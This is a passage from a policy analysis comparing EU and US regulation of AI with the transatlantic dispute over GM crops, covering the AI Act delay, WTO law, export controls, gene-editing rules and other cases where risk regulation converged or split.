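The EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI in July 2026, after a year and a half of American complaints. Some evidence suggests that the complaints contributed to the delay. Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Commission had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration as part of its plans to simplify digital law. The Commission proposed the postponement later that month.

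But Europeans had been asking for much the same thing. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The technical standards that companies needed were also late, so some delay would have been hard to avoid even without US pressure.

The stronger evidence is that the amendment kept the main duties of frontier developers, most of which are American. The administration had tried to influence those rules too, objecting in April 2025 to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, but the Commission published the code that July. Many of the companies that did get relief are European.

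American officials don't seem to have regarded the postponement as a concession. Five days after the Commission proposed it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was in Brussels offering "a cool steel and aluminum deal" in exchange for weaker technology rules (Bloomberg, *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025). Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, answered that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025).

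Both sides have kept to those positions. In April 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told Euronews (2026) that the EU could offer a "digital dialogue" but no changes to its legislation. In October, three months after the AI amendment took effect, the United States again refused to lower steel tariffs unless the EU went easier on platforms under the Digital Markets Act, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

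American pressure probably made it easier for the Commission to propose a delay that European companies already wanted. That would resemble the dispute over genetically modified crops, where the WTO complaint strengthened officials who wanted to restart approvals but persuaded few others.

### Could a country challenge AI rules at the WTO?

The WTO agreement used to decide the crop case is almost useless for challenging AI rules, because it covers risks from pests, diseases and toxins, not from software such as chatbots. Other WTO agreements could apply, depending on whether a product legally counts as a good or a service.

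| WTO agreement | What it covers | Possible dispute over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS) | Rules against pests, diseases and toxins | None likely |
| Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) | Technical rules for goods | EU requirements for AI in medical devices or machinery |
| General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) | Services, with the strongest duties in sectors a country has agreed to open | EU duties on chatbots and models offered online |
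| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) | Tariffs, discrimination and limits on trade in goods | American limits on chip exports |

The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade (TBT) in 2021, so it evidently accepted that the TBT agreement might cover parts of the law. A country could complain under that agreement that a rule restricted trade more than necessary. But it could not rely on the argument that defeated the Austrian ban, because neither the TBT agreement nor GATT requires rules to have a scientific basis, as Howse and Horn note. That would matter for frontier models, because experts still disagree about how to measure their danger.

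A case about Heron itself would probably fall under the services agreement. The EU made wide commitments on computer services in the 1990s, before anyone sold access to chatbots, so lawyers could dispute for years whether those commitments cover Heron. The agreement also has exceptions for measures that protect health, privacy or public order.

Discrimination would be the most promising complaint. ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) accuses the EU of having "reverse-engineered" the thresholds in the Digital Markets Act to catch American firms. Someone could say the same about the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, since American companies train most of the models above it. But the threshold applies equally to every developer, and Chinese developers exceed it too, as do some of Mistral's models by outside estimates. Regulators also have a plausible reason to examine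 the models trained with the most computation, whoever made them.

Even a good case at the WTO might not lead to a binding ruling. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the ruling without legal force. The United States therefore could not rely on the WTO to stop the AI Act, which gives it another reason to prefer Section 301. The EU could not rely on the WTO to stop an American tariff either.

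### Who in Europe gains from AI rules?

In late 2023 the French and German governments, with Mistral's encouragement, tried to keep binding rules for general-purpose models out of the AI Act. This is evidence against the law being protectionist, since European AI developers should have supported it if it were. Compliance costs can be harder to bear for a company of Mistral's size than for Google, which already employs large legal and safety teams.

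Other European businesses have more to gain. Firms that test and certify products will get work once the high-risk rules apply. Companies that build on American models get documentation they might otherwise struggle to obtain. Publishers and music companies lobbied for the duty to publish a summary of training data, which could help them demand payment for their work. They are perhaps the nearest equivalent to the pesticide makers, because a new technology threatens their established businesses. But American publishers have sued AI developers over the same issue, so the dispute is more between industries than between Europe and America.

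Reserving public contracts for European AI or cloud companies would be far better evidence of protectionism than a safety test that Mistral also has to pass, because there is less doubt about who would gain. European politicians increasingly support such measures to reduce dependence on American technology. In *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*, the law firm Steptoe expects them to cause more friction with Washington.

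### An exporter that also says no

In the crop dispute, the American government and American companies wanted the same thing. Monsanto wanted to sell its seed, farmers wanted to sell their harvest, and officials in Washington pressed reluctant buyers on their behalf. No American agency argued that Roundup Ready soybeans were too dangerous to export.

The US government both promotes and restricts AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to other countries. The following month the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and agreed to work on security rules to keep the technology from leaking to rivals.

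The restrictions go back to October 2022, when the Biden administration limited sales of advanced chips to China. China complained to the WTO that December, and the United States answered that national security was not a matter for a trade panel. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world. It exempted ten EU countries but would have limited sales to the other 17, including Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

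The newest limit took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting time overseas on Nvidia chips that they could not import. Even if the chips stay where they are, the owner of a data centre outside China may now need a US licence to serve a Chinese customer.

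Washington has also applied export controls to finished models, as it did to Anthropic's in June 2026. That makes American complaints about European caution harder to defend. The WTO panel ruled against Austria partly because the EU's own scientists had accepted the maize that Austria banned. If the Commission restricted Heron for its hacking ability after the Commerce Department had stopped its export for the same reason, the Americans would be challenging a judgement they had made themselves. They could still object to fines and paperwork, or say that they trust themselves but not foreigners with a dangerous model, but neither argument would help much in a dispute about whether the danger was real.

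It also gives Europeans reason to fear losing American supply. When American maize became unsaleable in Spain, importers bought from Argentina. Europeans would have more trouble replacing Nvidia's chips or the best American models, so a threat to cut off supply could frighten their governments more than a tariff on cars. That risk is also a reason to subsidise Mistral, or to buy from it even when an American model is better. If Europe does become protectionist about AI, American export controls may be a bigger cause than the AI Act.

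## Did the split last?

The split has lasted for the crops that started the dispute. Roundup Ready soybeans and Bt maize still need EU approval and labels, and European farmers still plant only one GM crop. In 2026 the EU relaxed its rules for many gene-edited plants, which hardly existed in the 1990s, but the change will not apply until July 2028. The EU took much less time to soften the AI Act.

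### The 2015 opt-outs

After 2004 the Commission kept approving GM crops that governments could not agree on, and some governments kept banning them at home. To resolve this, the Commission proposed in 2010 that the EU continue to assess safety but let each country decide whether its farmers could plant an approved crop.

Seed companies objected that a government had no reason to ban a crop the EU had found safe. AFP's *15 EU nations opt to stay GMO-free* (2015) reports that some opponents of GM crops also disliked the proposal, because they wanted a general ban and thought a patchwork of national rules would let GM food in "by the back door". Neither side could win outright, and the proposal became law as Directive 2015/412, in force since April 2015.

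The directive lets a government restrict planting without the new evidence of danger that the old safeguard clause required. While an application is pending, a government can ask the company to leave its territory out, without giving a reason. Once the EU has approved a crop, a government can still ban planting for reasons that the EU's risk assessment does not cover, such as land use or farm policy.

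NFU's *Two thirds of EU countries opt out of growing GMOs* lists the nineteen countries that used the directive by the first deadline, in October 2015. Seventeen, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland, asked to exclude their whole territory, though Germany made an exception for research. Belgium asked to exclude only Wallonia, and the United Kingdom only Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Ireland did not apply, because nobody was going to grow GM crops there.

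The opt-outs did not change what farmers grew. None of the five countries then growing GM maize opted out, as the US Department of Agriculture pointed out in World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*. The companies had little reason to fight the opt-outs. Monsanto had announced in 2013 that it would stop seeking approval to grow new GM crops in Europe, calling the EU "effectively a conventional seed market" (ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013)).

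The legal scholar Mary Dobbs, writing when the directive was new, called it a striking case of "de-harmonisation" (Dobbs (2015)). Some governments kept opposing crops for everyone else even after they could keep them out of their own fields, despite hopes that they would stop. In 2017 national officials voted on two more insect-resistant maizes and reached no majority. Several governments that had already opted out voted against. The Commission could have approved both maizes but never did.

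### One maize in the fields, many in the feed

Spanish farmers have grown Bt maize since 1998, but the EU's GM area fell from about 140,000 hectares in 2013 (The Non-GMO Report, 2024) to about 46,000 in 2023, before partly recovering. Slovakia and the Czech Republic last planted MON 810 in 2016, according to Inf'OGM's *Europe*. France grows no Bt maize, but its food safety agency was still commenting on the monitoring of Spanish and Portuguese fields in January 2026 (Anses, *Note d’appui scientifique et technique*, 2026).

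Meanwhile, imports have continued. In March 2026 the Commission renewed its approval of T25, a herbicide-tolerant maize from the April 1998 batch, for food and feed but not for planting, according to Biosafety Clearing-House's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/518* (2026).

### What the 2026 regulation changes

Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, adopted on 17 June 2026, divides plants made with "new genomic techniques" into two categories. These techniques are gene editing and the insertion of genes from plants that a breeder could have crossed with the crop.

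Category 1 is for plants whose changes could have arisen naturally or by conventional breeding. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) turns that idea into numbers:

- An edit may add or replace up to 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, or delete any number of them.
- The part of a gene that codes for a protein may contain at most three such edits.
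- The whole plant may have at most 20 changes for each copy of its genome.

Suppose a breeder makes a low-gluten wheat by deleting parts of 30 gluten genes. Bread wheat has six copies of its genome, so up to 120 changes are allowed, and this wheat qualifies easily. The breeder sends the evidence to a national authority before a field trial, or to the EU before a sale. Officials check the plant against the criteria without assessing its risks. Once the plant passes, its offspring from ordinary crossing need no further check.

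Governments also lose their usual means of delay. Other countries can object to a national authority's finding only by arguing that the plant fails the criteria. When the decision is made at EU level, national officials advise the Commission but cannot block its decision.

All other plants made with these techniques fall into category 2 and stay under GM law, with some allowance for simpler risk assessments. A plant is automatically in category 2 if it tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide. Crops with genes from unrelated species are outside the regulation, and according to its preamble there is "no indication" that the rules for them need to change.

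| Plant | EU approval under GM law | Label on food | National ban on planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited, category 1 | No, only a check of its status | No, only on seed | No |
| Gene-edited, category 2 | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Gene from an unrelated species | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Older mutation breeding | No | No | No |

How a plant was bred still partly determines how the EU regulates it, although Parliament presented the reform as judging plants by their final genetics (Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*). The preamble says herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique", yet the exclusion of these crops applies only to the new techniques. A gene-edited canola that tolerates a herbicide would still need EU approval as a GM crop, while an older mutation-bred canola with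 a very similar change would not. Organic farmers also may not use category 1 plants, even though the law treats them as equivalent to conventional ones.

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GM rules cover these plants, according to the European Commission.

### A narrow majority and two lawsuits

The reform passed narrowly. The 18 governments that endorsed the deal in December 2025 represented about 66% of the EU's population, just above the required 65% (Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*). If a country the size of Portugal had changed sides, the deal would have failed.

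In the formal vote in April 2026, Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to the Council of the EU. All five governments that had called in 1999 for a halt to approvals (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) voted in favour. They could do so without changing their position on the older crops.

Supporters included farmers as well as seed companies. The farm lobby Copa-Cogeca called the vote a "landmark decision". ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 organisations from across the food industry welcomed it. They expect crops that withstand drought and disease better and need less pesticide.

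The Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026) puts the cost of keeping the EU's old rules for gene-edited plants at €171 billion to €335 billion a year. The institute is an American think tank that favours biotechnology. Its figure is hard to believe as an estimate for farming alone, since all of EU agriculture adds a little over €200 billion a year to the economy. The paper's more useful evidence is that more than a third of companies working on the new techniques cut back or stopped that research after the EU's top court ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants were GM organisms.

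Friends of the Earth Europe called the vote "a dark day for European citizens" in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). It overstated the change when it said that the plants would escape all safety checks, tracing and labelling, and that nobody would be accountable for any harm. Ordinary food law and environmental liability rules still apply, a public database will list the plants, and seed bags will carry a label. But shoppers will see no label, and nobody will have to assess a category 1 plant's risks just because a breeder edited its genes.

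The critics' concern about patents is harder to answer. A company can patent an edited trait, and small breeders fear being sued over a similar trait that arose naturally. Parliament rejected amendments to limit such patents. The regulation requires applicants to disclose the patents they know of, but fair licensing depends on a voluntary code of conduct.

Slovakia's government and a group led by German organic plant breeders have challenged the regulation in EU courts (GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). The Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, said there was no evidence that the plants were safe, though the Slovak Academy of Sciences supports the regulation. According to the consumer group SAFE (2026), which backs the Slovak case, the government argues that the 2018 ruling requires the same rules for all GM organisms.

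That argument looks weak on its own, because the court was interpreting a directive, which legislators can change. An argument from the precautionary principle would be a stronger challenge to the regulation, because the principle is in the EU's treaties, which legislators cannot override.

### The American rules went backwards

The United States had already tried a similar reform. In May 2020 the Department of Agriculture rewrote Part 340, its rules for engineered organisms, to focus on a plant's properties instead of the method used to make it. Environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the new version, holding that the department had broken the law on how agencies make rules.

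The ruling restored the old Part 340 and its plant-pest test. This made American regulation more process-based about 18 months before the EU voted to make its own rules less so.

The department may now abandon Part 340 altogether. In May, USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) reported that decades of reviews had found no distinct set of risks in engineered plants. The department asked whether it could regulate them under Part 330, its general rules on plant pests, and how that would affect trade. In November it was still handling petitions under the old rules, including one for an engineered maize, according to Bergeson's *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (2026).

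These petitions require a developer to show that its plant poses no pest risk. By the Breakthrough Institute's count, large companies filed about 77% of the petitions for plants with inserted genes in 2015–2020 and 2025, which suggests that smaller developers struggle with the cost.

If the department drops Part 340, the gap between US and EU rules will narrow for gene-edited plants and widen for the older kind of GM crop. An American developer could then insert a gene from another species into a crop with no special review by the department, while the EU would still require full approval.

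### Why the rules stayed so long

The EU's voting rules made GM law hard to apply and hard to relax. But several governments changed their minds over the years, and for most of that time few people were pressing them to do so.

The businesses that might have fought the rules hardest had adapted to them. Livestock farmers could import GM feed, and food makers had changed their recipes. Shoppers noticed little loss because non-GM ingredients were easy to buy. Some European maize growers lost a useful defence against insects, but many growers farmed where the corn borer was a minor pest.

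The rules began as a burden on some companies, but other businesses came to depend on them. Organic farmers, non-GM grain suppliers and shops selling "GM-free" food benefit when labels and records keep GM and non-GM crops apart. The coalition behind the German lawsuit includes food processors and traders as well as plant breeders (GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*).

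The broad legal definition of a GM organism also mattered. It automatically brought gene-edited plants under the old rules, so exempting them required a new law.

### What loosened them

Politicians could relax the rules for gene-edited crops without reopening the argument over Roundup Ready soybeans. Many edited plants contain no foreign gene, so supporters could present gene editing as a faster kind of ordinary breeding.

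Scientific advice made this easier. A 2021 Commission study concluded that GM law was unsuitable for some of the new techniques, partly because laboratories often cannot distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one. But science alone did not determine the policy. The EU faced much the same problem with refined soybean oil in 2003 and required paper records, whereas in 2026 it treated the problem as a reason to drop the requirement.

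Drought and competitiveness gave politicians further reasons to act, though drought seems to have helped the case for gene editing only because gene editing was already more acceptable than GM. The Commission proposed the reform in July 2023, a year after a drought had cut the EU's maize harvest by about a quarter. In *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), the European Parliament promises hardier crops and less dependence on imports. Monsanto had been selling a drought-tolerant GM maize in the United States since 2013, but European governments showed no interest in growing it.

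### The AI Act changed sooner

On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament voted to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The next day, it voted to relax the rules on gene-edited plants. The AI proposal had taken seven months to reach this stage, and the plant proposal almost three years. The AI amendment took effect just before the Act's second anniversary. The plant reform came 36 years after the first GM directive and eight years after the ruling on gene editing.

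AI rules may be less fixed. The high-risk duties did not yet apply to anyone, so few companies had reorganised their products around them and few businesses depended on them. Among the duties already in force, however, the EU kept its main requirements for general-purpose models and added to its list of banned practices. This suggests that AI rules are easy to loosen before they take effect, but it is little evidence of how easy they will be to loosen afterwards.

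In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks the delay has only postponed the problem. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they leave in place what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems. She is mostly right about the text, since a hiring tool launched in 2028 will face much the same duties as one launched in 2026 would have. But the grace period for products already on sale is a real concession, and the deadline could be postponed again.

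Competition probably matters more in AI too. European seed companies and farmers wanted GM crops in the 1990s, but supermarkets and food makers had little use for them. Most large European companies want to use AI, and many of them asked for a delay. But competition cannot explain everything, because the EU kept the duties for frontier developers even though its own contender, Mistral, competes with much richer American companies.

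The December 2027 deadline for hiring tools and other listed uses should help distinguish between these explanations. If the late technical standards and national authorities are ready by then but the EU postpones the duties again, competition will be the more likely reason. If the duties take effect, companies will start paying for compliance, and the firms that test and certify their products will have a reason to defend the rules, as organic breeders now defend GM law.

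## How often do American and European risk rules split at all?

American and European rules on health, safety and the environment have been about equally strict on average since 1970. Where they differ, either side may be stricter. People study GM crop rules because they split, so this case is a poor guide to how often rules split. A forecast for AI should also consider cases where the two sides agreed from the start or came together later.

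### A random sample of 100 risks

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, chose risks at random to avoid relying on famous disputes. They spent about a year collecting lists of risks, mostly from academic studies of what people worry about. After merging duplicates, they had 2,878 risks and drew 100. The sample ranged from drink-driving and smog to snowboarding and sake.

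For each year from 1970 to 2004, two of the researchers separately judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules on each risk. They scored a year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. They rated their confidence in their judgements so that doubtful ones counted for less, and settled disagreements by discussion.

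The average score was 0.04 with the confidence ratings and −0.02 without them, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. The shift was equivalent to moving three to six of the 100 risks from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

The individual risks varied much more than the average suggests:

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
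|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout (including 12 with no information) | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became stricter relative to the United States | 21 |
| United States became stricter relative to Europe | 14 |
| Back and forth, or no simple pattern | 12 |

According to the detailed counts behind this table, one side had stricter rules for at least 46 of the 100 risks at the end of the period. Differences in strictness are therefore common, but splits must be rarer because most differences don't keep a product off the market. For example, the United States was stricter on roller coasters, but that hardly divides the world market for them. Hammitt and colleagues did not count splits, so we can't use their study to calculate the percentage chance that AI rules will split.

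The scores are also rough. They compare laws as written, not as enforced, and treat a slightly stricter rule the same as a much stricter one. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, list the final score for each risk. Four entries concern genetic engineering, and each scores 0.29, well below sleep deprivation at 0.63. One reason these scores are low is that they average 35 years, and GM crops were on the market for fewer than ten of them. Some entries also overlap, such as roller coasters, amusement park rides and theme parks, so the sample contains fewer than 100 independent cases.

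### Why Vogel reads the record differently

Fabry and Garbasso were summarising a 2011 book of the same title, which Wiener and Hammitt edited with Michael Rogers and Peter Sand. It combines the random sample with a dozen case studies, whose results were also mixed. Europe was stricter on GM food, beef hormones, toxic chemicals and climate change, and the United States was stricter on smoking, fine-particle air pollution and terrorism.

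The most surprising case is mad cow disease, which did much to make Europeans distrust their regulators. The United States banned British beef earlier than the EU did and kept its ban far longer. It also turned away blood donors who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, although no study had yet shown that blood could transmit the human form of the disease.

David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) argues instead that Europe replaced the United States as the stricter regulator around 1990. Vogel's summary for The Regulatory Review cites European bans on antibiotics in animal feed and on hazardous materials in electronics. It attributes the shift to public alarm in Europe, Republican opposition to regulation, and American demands for more evidence of risk before regulators act.

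In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues object that the last of these causes doesn't fit the dates. American presidents had required agencies to weigh costs and benefits since at least the early 1980s, and the EU adopted a similar system after 2001.

The two books agree about which side was stricter on every risk they both study except mad cow disease. They disagree mainly about which risks to study. Vogel chose prominent health and safety risks that businesses cause. Wiener and colleagues rechecked their sample and found that businesses caused at least 80 of the 100 risks. Of those, only five had switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

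Vogel (2013), in *A more Sophisticated Understanding of the Politics of Precaution*, suggested that the sample would show a larger shift if important risks were weighted more heavily. Wiener and colleagues replied that tobacco and fine particles are the most harmful risks in either book, and that the United States had been stricter than Europe on both since 1990.

Wiener and colleagues have the better argument about regulation as a whole. But counting only complete reversals understates Vogel's case, since Europe became stricter relative to the United States on 21 risks, and the reverse happened on 14. AI also resembles the cases Vogel chose more than it resembles a randomly chosen risk, because it is a new and heavily publicised technology sold by large companies. Even among Vogel's cases, some rules split and others converged, so it helps to look at what the converging ones had in common.

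### Drugs and aircraft

The United States and Europe began to tighten drug regulation after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. Doctors linked the drug to the defects only after around 10,000 cases, according to IRGC's *Transatlantic Patterns of Risk Regulation* (2017), a report first written for the European Parliament. For years afterwards, each country required its own tests and paperwork.

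In 1990 the FDA, the European Commission and Japan's health ministry joined with the drug industry's associations to remove these differences, as BfArM's *ICH* recounts. Their organisation, now called the International Council for Harmonisation, writes common guidelines for testing drugs. It also designed a standard application file that lets companies send largely the same evidence to every regulator. By June 2026 the council had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026).

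Each regulator makes its own decision, but the decisions are usually similar. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* covers 2013 to 2023 and finds that drugs approved on both sides reached the EU about a month later than the US on average. Regulators can also reach the same result through different reasoning. *FDA first to global follow-on* finds that 19 of 28 fast-tracked European approvals of cancer drugs relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed from it in some part of the analysis.

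Many drugs for rare diseases are sold in the United States but not in the EU. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) covers 814 American approvals of such drugs for particular uses. By the end of 2023 the EU had not authorised 271 of them, but the European regulator had refused only nine. In most of the other cases the company had never applied, probably because it expected to earn too little. A product's absence from one market is therefore weak evidence that the rules have split. So is an AI company's late launch in Europe, even if the company blames regulation.

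Aircraft regulators go further and rely on each other's work. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries recognise one another's certificates of airworthiness that meet minimum international standards. A US–EU agreement in force since 2011 lets each side accept most of the other's findings about a new design and concentrate on its unusual features.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, tested this trust. They killed 346 people and exposed serious failings in the American certification of the aircraft. European regulators grounded it a day before the Americans did, then carried out their own review and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA, the American regulator. They became more sceptical of American findings but kept the agreement.

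### Data protection and beef

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people rights over their personal data whatever kind of company holds it. American privacy law combines state statutes with federal rules for particular sectors such as health care.

Many companies adapted to the stricter European rules, an example of what scholars call the Brussels effect. Microsoft offered the regulation's main rights to its customers worldwide. But Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe and North America away from its Irish subsidiary, which put those users beyond the regulation's reach. Some American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, blocked European readers. The EU's top court also struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance.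 A third arrangement dates from 2023.

Beef is the clearest split of the four. American regulators have allowed growth hormones in cattle since the 1950s. European ministers agreed to ban them in 1985, after a scandal over hormone residues in Italian baby food. Fabry and Garbasso add that the ministers feared different national bans would divide the common market, a concern familiar from GM crops.

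The EU has kept the ban despite losing at the WTO and facing American tariffs. In 2009 the two sides agreed that the EU would let in more beef from untreated cattle under a quota and the United States would limit its tariffs. A 2019 deal reserved most of that quota for American farmers, some of whom now raise cattle without hormones specially for Europe.

The EU also forbids its farmers to use the hormone that raises cows' milk yield, but IRGC notes that American butter and milk powder still sell there. So governments can disagree about a farming method for decades without closing their markets to the product.

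### What the converging cases share

| | Regulators share data | Companies want one file | Both publics recognise the harm | The same product must satisfy both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data protection | Little | Often | Partly | No |
| Beef hormones | Same studies, different conclusions | Little need | No | No |

These conditions reinforce one another. A drug trial costs so much that no company wants to run it twice, and an aircraft certified in Seattle has to be lawful when it lands in Paris. A beef exporter, however, can keep a separate herd for export, and a website can show different pages in different countries.

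Drugs and aircraft meet all four conditions, so they can't show which one matters most. GM crops help a little because they met only three. Regulators on both sides had much the same evidence, seed companies wanted a single approval, and grain from many farms crossed the Atlantic mixed together, but there was no harm that both publics recognised. This suggests that a recognised harm matters more than the other conditions, though it isn't always enough. Both publics feared mad cow disease, and American rules still kept European beef out for years.

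### How AI compares

AI regulators share much less data than drug regulators do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described methods for evaluating AI as "nascent and ad hoc", with no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to what people can do. British and American government testers examined an Anthropic model together in 2024, which shows that sharing is possible. But the main American test of hacking ability is now classified, and the European Commission has had little time to gather its own evidence.

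A single file is more feasible for AI, at least for frontier models, because a developer can use much the same tests for the EU and California. Bommasani and colleagues urged California to align its standards with other governments' to reduce the burden on developers. A company that sells a hiring tool only in Texas has no reason to want aligned standards, because preparing a European file would add expense without any benefit.

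Whether Americans and Europeans agree about a harm depends on the kind of harm. Sexual images of real people made without their consent have obvious victims, and the rules have moved in the same direction on both sides of the Atlantic. Besides the bans in the EU and Minnesota, a 2025 federal law requires American platforms to remove the images. Agreement is harder on catastrophic risks, because no such catastrophe has happened yet and experts disagree about how likely one is. Even so, majorities on both sides want safety rules.

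Whether an AI model can differ between countries depends on how people get it. A model that anyone can download is the same file in Ohio and in Austria, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can offer different versions in different countries, as it could with a website.

Frontier models therefore fall between drugs and data protection. One set of tests can serve every regulator, as with drugs, but a company can vary or withdraw the service country by country, as with data protection. Hiring tools are closer to data protection on every point. Better sharing of test results would make the regulation of frontier models more like that of drugs, and governments could arrange this without passing the same laws.

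### What one analogy can show

Someone who compared AI only with drugs would expect the rules to converge, while someone who compared it only with beef would expect a permanent split, so each forecast depends mostly on the choice of comparison.

Scholars have argued most about comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often dismiss the comparison because AI is software with thousands of uses, and private companies develop most of it. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even between very different things, and finds three such uses in the literature.

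Nuclear history offers concepts for thinking about AI. Some strategists have adapted nuclear deterrence into a theory in which rival powers hold back from seeking AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's systems. Nuclear history also offers warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control, and the Soviet Union refused because it thought the plan would preserve the American lead. An AI treaty that froze one country's advantage could fail for the same reason. Still, governments seriously discussed the plan, though such an idea would normally sound far-fetched, and that precedent makes it easier to raise equally ambitious ideas for AI.

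None of these uses gives a probability. Hatz points out that history happened only once, so we can't see what would have happened otherwise. The review is also biased because it includes only works by people who thought nuclear history had useful lessons, though many of them reject specific ideas drawn from it, such as an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The GM crop dispute is most useful for suggesting mechanisms to look for in AI regulation, such as votes that let a minority of governments hold up approvals. The AI Act gives governments no such vote on frontier models, and we can check this without assuming that AI resembles maize in any other way. The history of GM crops can't show how likely European governments are to demand that vote after a serious accident, because there has been no comparable accident with AI.

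## What did the split do to international standards, and what does that predict for AI safety?

The United States and the EU each tried to write its own approach to GM crops into international rules. They agreed on how to test a GM food for safety but not on what a government could do with the results. Countries that traded with both had to guess which side to please. AI safety standards are at an earlier stage, but governments are already finding it easier to agree on testing than on anything else.

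### A treaty for cautious importers

The EU got much of what it wanted in the Cartagena Protocol, a UN treaty on trade in living GM organisms. Governments adopted it in Montreal in January 2000. The treaty gives an importing country the right to decide whether to accept GM seed before it first arrives (Centre for International Law, *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*, 2000). The exporting side must notify the country's authorities in writing. The authorities then have 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide, and a missed deadline does not count as consent.

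The authorities must base their decision on a risk assessment, but they can refuse the seed even when there is a "lack of scientific certainty" about possible harm. WTO rules gave countries less room to refuse, and a WTO panel ruled against Austria's maize ban.

Grain exporters won an exemption from the advance procedure for soybeans and maize meant for food, feed or processing, which make up most of the trade. A government that approves such a crop at home has 15 days to tell the other governments through a shared database, and each importing country then applies its own law.

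The negotiators never settled which rules would prevail if the protocol conflicted with the WTO's. Under the preamble, the protocol doesn't change anyone's rights under existing agreements, but it isn't subordinate to those agreements either, so each side could quote the provision it preferred.

The protocol had 173 parties by July 2026, including the EU, China, Brazil and India, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026). The United States, Canada and Argentina, which took the EU to the WTO, are not parties. The protocol took effect in September 2003, within weeks of the WTO setting up its panel, so the two sides argued for three years under different sets of rules.

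### Twenty years on a label

Governments write common food standards through Codex Alimentarius, a body under two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization. The standards are voluntary, but they gained legal weight in 1995, when the WTO began to presume that food safety rules conforming to them were lawful.

In July 2003 Codex adopted guidelines for assessing GM food at a meeting of 127 countries. They cover safety checks before sale, tests for allergies and monitoring afterwards, according to the FAO's *New Guidelines on Genetically Modified and Irradiated Food*. Like the FDA's policy, they start by comparing GM food with conventional food, as Codex Alimentarius' *Biotechnology* explains. Codex secretary Alan Randell said a country could now rely on another's assessment if the science was sound, and "move directly to deciding how to manage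 the marketing of that food".

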